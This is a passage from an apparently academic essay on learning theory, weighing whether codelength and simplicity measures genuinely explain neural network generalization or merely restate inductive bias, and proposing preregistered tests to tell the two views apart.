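In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2023) argues that learning theory supports a preference for simple classes of hypotheses rather than simple individual hypotheses. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which doesn't depend on how its members are described. The sine curves sin(αx) need only one parameter, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable α can fit any labels on arbitrarily large sets of inputs. Sterkenburg defends the preference for simple classes as a means to an end, arguing that anyone who wants training error to be a reliable guide to test error should use a class with a low VC dimension.

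Sterkenburg extends the argument to learners that start with a series of increasingly rich function classes and accept a worse fit in return for an earlier class. He argues that this is worth doing even for someone who doesn't believe the world is simple. His example has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If class 25 already contains the best function, the error term in the guarantee is about half what it would be without the division into classes. If only class 100 contains it, the error term is about 2% larger. The learner can also tell which case is likely, because low training error in an early class suggests a lucky choice of series, while high training error or a function chosen from a late class suggests a poor one.

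The argument justifies fixing some order of preference in advance, but Sterkenburg says explicitly that it can't determine which order is right. He also makes no claim about dropout or early stopping, and he leaves networks that generalize without any explicit penalty for later work. Those networks are what made generalization puzzling. His argument explains why a preference for simplicity would have been sensible for them, but it doesn't show that training has such a preference.

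### Redescription or evidence?

The case against codelength as an explanation starts from the earlier objection that it merely renames the learner's inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, since every prior corresponds to a code, "simplicity" seems to cover any preference at all. Judea Pearl, who linked short descriptions to reliable generalization in 1978, saw this difficulty before Herrmann pressed it. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Pearl writes that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis", because only the number of hypotheses mattered.

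The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds, as Sterkenburg reports, that appeals to simplicity stand in for particular facts about the subject being studied. Fitting simple curves works when the way we write the curves and the order in which we try them match the processes that produced the data. On this view, a short codeword for an image classifier only restates, in bits, how well its architecture matches photographs and their labels.

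Defenders can answer that when a code is fixed once and used on many unrelated tasks, its success is evidence because it could have failed. Ebtekar and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that real datasets and machine learning models share "low-complexity structure", which lets one class of models work across many domains.

The functions on 19 points show how strong such evidence can be. Suppose ten unrelated tasks each supply three labels, and a linear function fits the labels in every task. Encoding the 30 labels without any class takes 127 bits. Naming the linear class once, out of the 361 classes described above, takes 8.5 bits, and naming one function for each task takes another 85, for a total of 93.5. For random labels, the chance of a saving this large is about one in 17 billion. Someone who tailors a class to each task has to name a new class every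 time, which brings the total to 170 bits, more than the labels take without any class. The regularity across the ten tasks exists whether or not the preference for linear functions is called a bias.

Real tasks, however, are not a random sample. Researchers publish benchmarks on which progress seems possible and adjust architectures until results on those benchmarks improve. In a textbook that Sterkenburg cites, Duda and colleagues suggest that people tend to ignore problems on which a preference for simplicity fails. If so, success on many benchmarks is partly due to how the problems were selected.

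A deeper objection is that past success alone can't justify trusting a code on the next task, as the counting argument described earlier shows. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with creatures that each compute a fixed function on the 19 points and survive a day only if their output equals that day's input. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right on those inputs, but if every function was equally common at the start, only one in 19 of them survives a day with a new input. For selection to produce creatures that generalize, the starting population must already have favoured suitable functions.

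This objection defeats the claim that past success proves a code trustworthy, but explaining that success doesn't require such proof. We can assume that tasks share structure and ask whether the networks succeeded by exploiting it. Sterkenburg similarly says that if the natural way of describing hypotheses usually gives small classes of simple ones, this may help explain why preferring simple hypotheses tends to work, although it doesn't justify the preference.

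The critics are right about any codelength fitted to a single success, because it would have been short whatever the network had learned. Their objection is weaker when the code was fixed beforehand and then compressed the labels of many tasks, since most possible codes would have failed to do so. Even then, the evidence supports a match between the tasks and the learner, and it favours one code over another only where the two codes make different predictions.

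### Tests that could separate the two views

Researchers could register a code in advance by publishing it with its side information. They would then compute codelengths for networks that fit their training labels equally well and predict which will have the lower test error before anyone measures it. The tasks should come from fields whose data did not influence the code's design. The predictions should get worse as the tasks become less familiar if codelength only reflects a bias that engineers acquired from familiar data, but should remain accurate if the code captures structure that unrelated tasks share.

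Networks trained only on the output of random programs offer a related test, because their training data contain no photographs or human text. Ebtekar and colleagues mention several such projects, but caution that fitting this output does not determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs, so the architecture must be partly responsible for any success.

A second test is whether independently designed codes agree. Qiu and colleagues provide a clear case of disagreement, in which two codes rank small and large language models in opposite orders. At 4 bits per weight, a model with more weights always has a longer description. Under the requential code, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller models that reached the same loss, over a range of about a hundredfold in size. Ensembles of up to eight models also had shorter descriptions than a single model with the same loss.

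The requential code tracks test loss better than the 4-bit code does. With the amount of data fixed, larger models predicted new text better and had better requential bounds, while the 4-bit bound was competitive only for small models. But the requential codelength adds up how far the student lags behind its teacher, so a model that learns faster gets a shorter description, and learning quickly from limited data is close to what the codelength is supposed to explain. Qiu and colleagues also point out that larger models use more computation for encoding and decoding, and that smaller models might compress further if they used as much.

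Disagreement can also come from poor estimates. In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, the estimated information in the weights tracked generalization much less closely than the prequential regret did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a distribution over so many weights. A fair comparison of codes would first have to rule out estimation error.

Predicting failures is the most demanding test, because a flexible account can describe any success after the fact. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its codelength grew fast enough that the bound was best after about one pass. The code predicts that further passes will increasingly produce memorization. Yang and colleagues found three networks with negative regret among 99 trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100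 categories. A description length can't be negative, so the theory doesn't apply to them. All three had underfitted badly, with training accuracy below 25%, and the theorem's conditions already excluded such networks.

Setting the failures aside would amount to choosing the code after seeing the results, unless a condition for doing so had been stated in advance. The same applies to the step function f₃. A code that favours low-degree polynomials predicts that its users will fail on f₃, and they do. They can add a short codeword for step functions, which slightly lengthens the codewords for everything else, but success on f₃ would then no longer count as a prediction.
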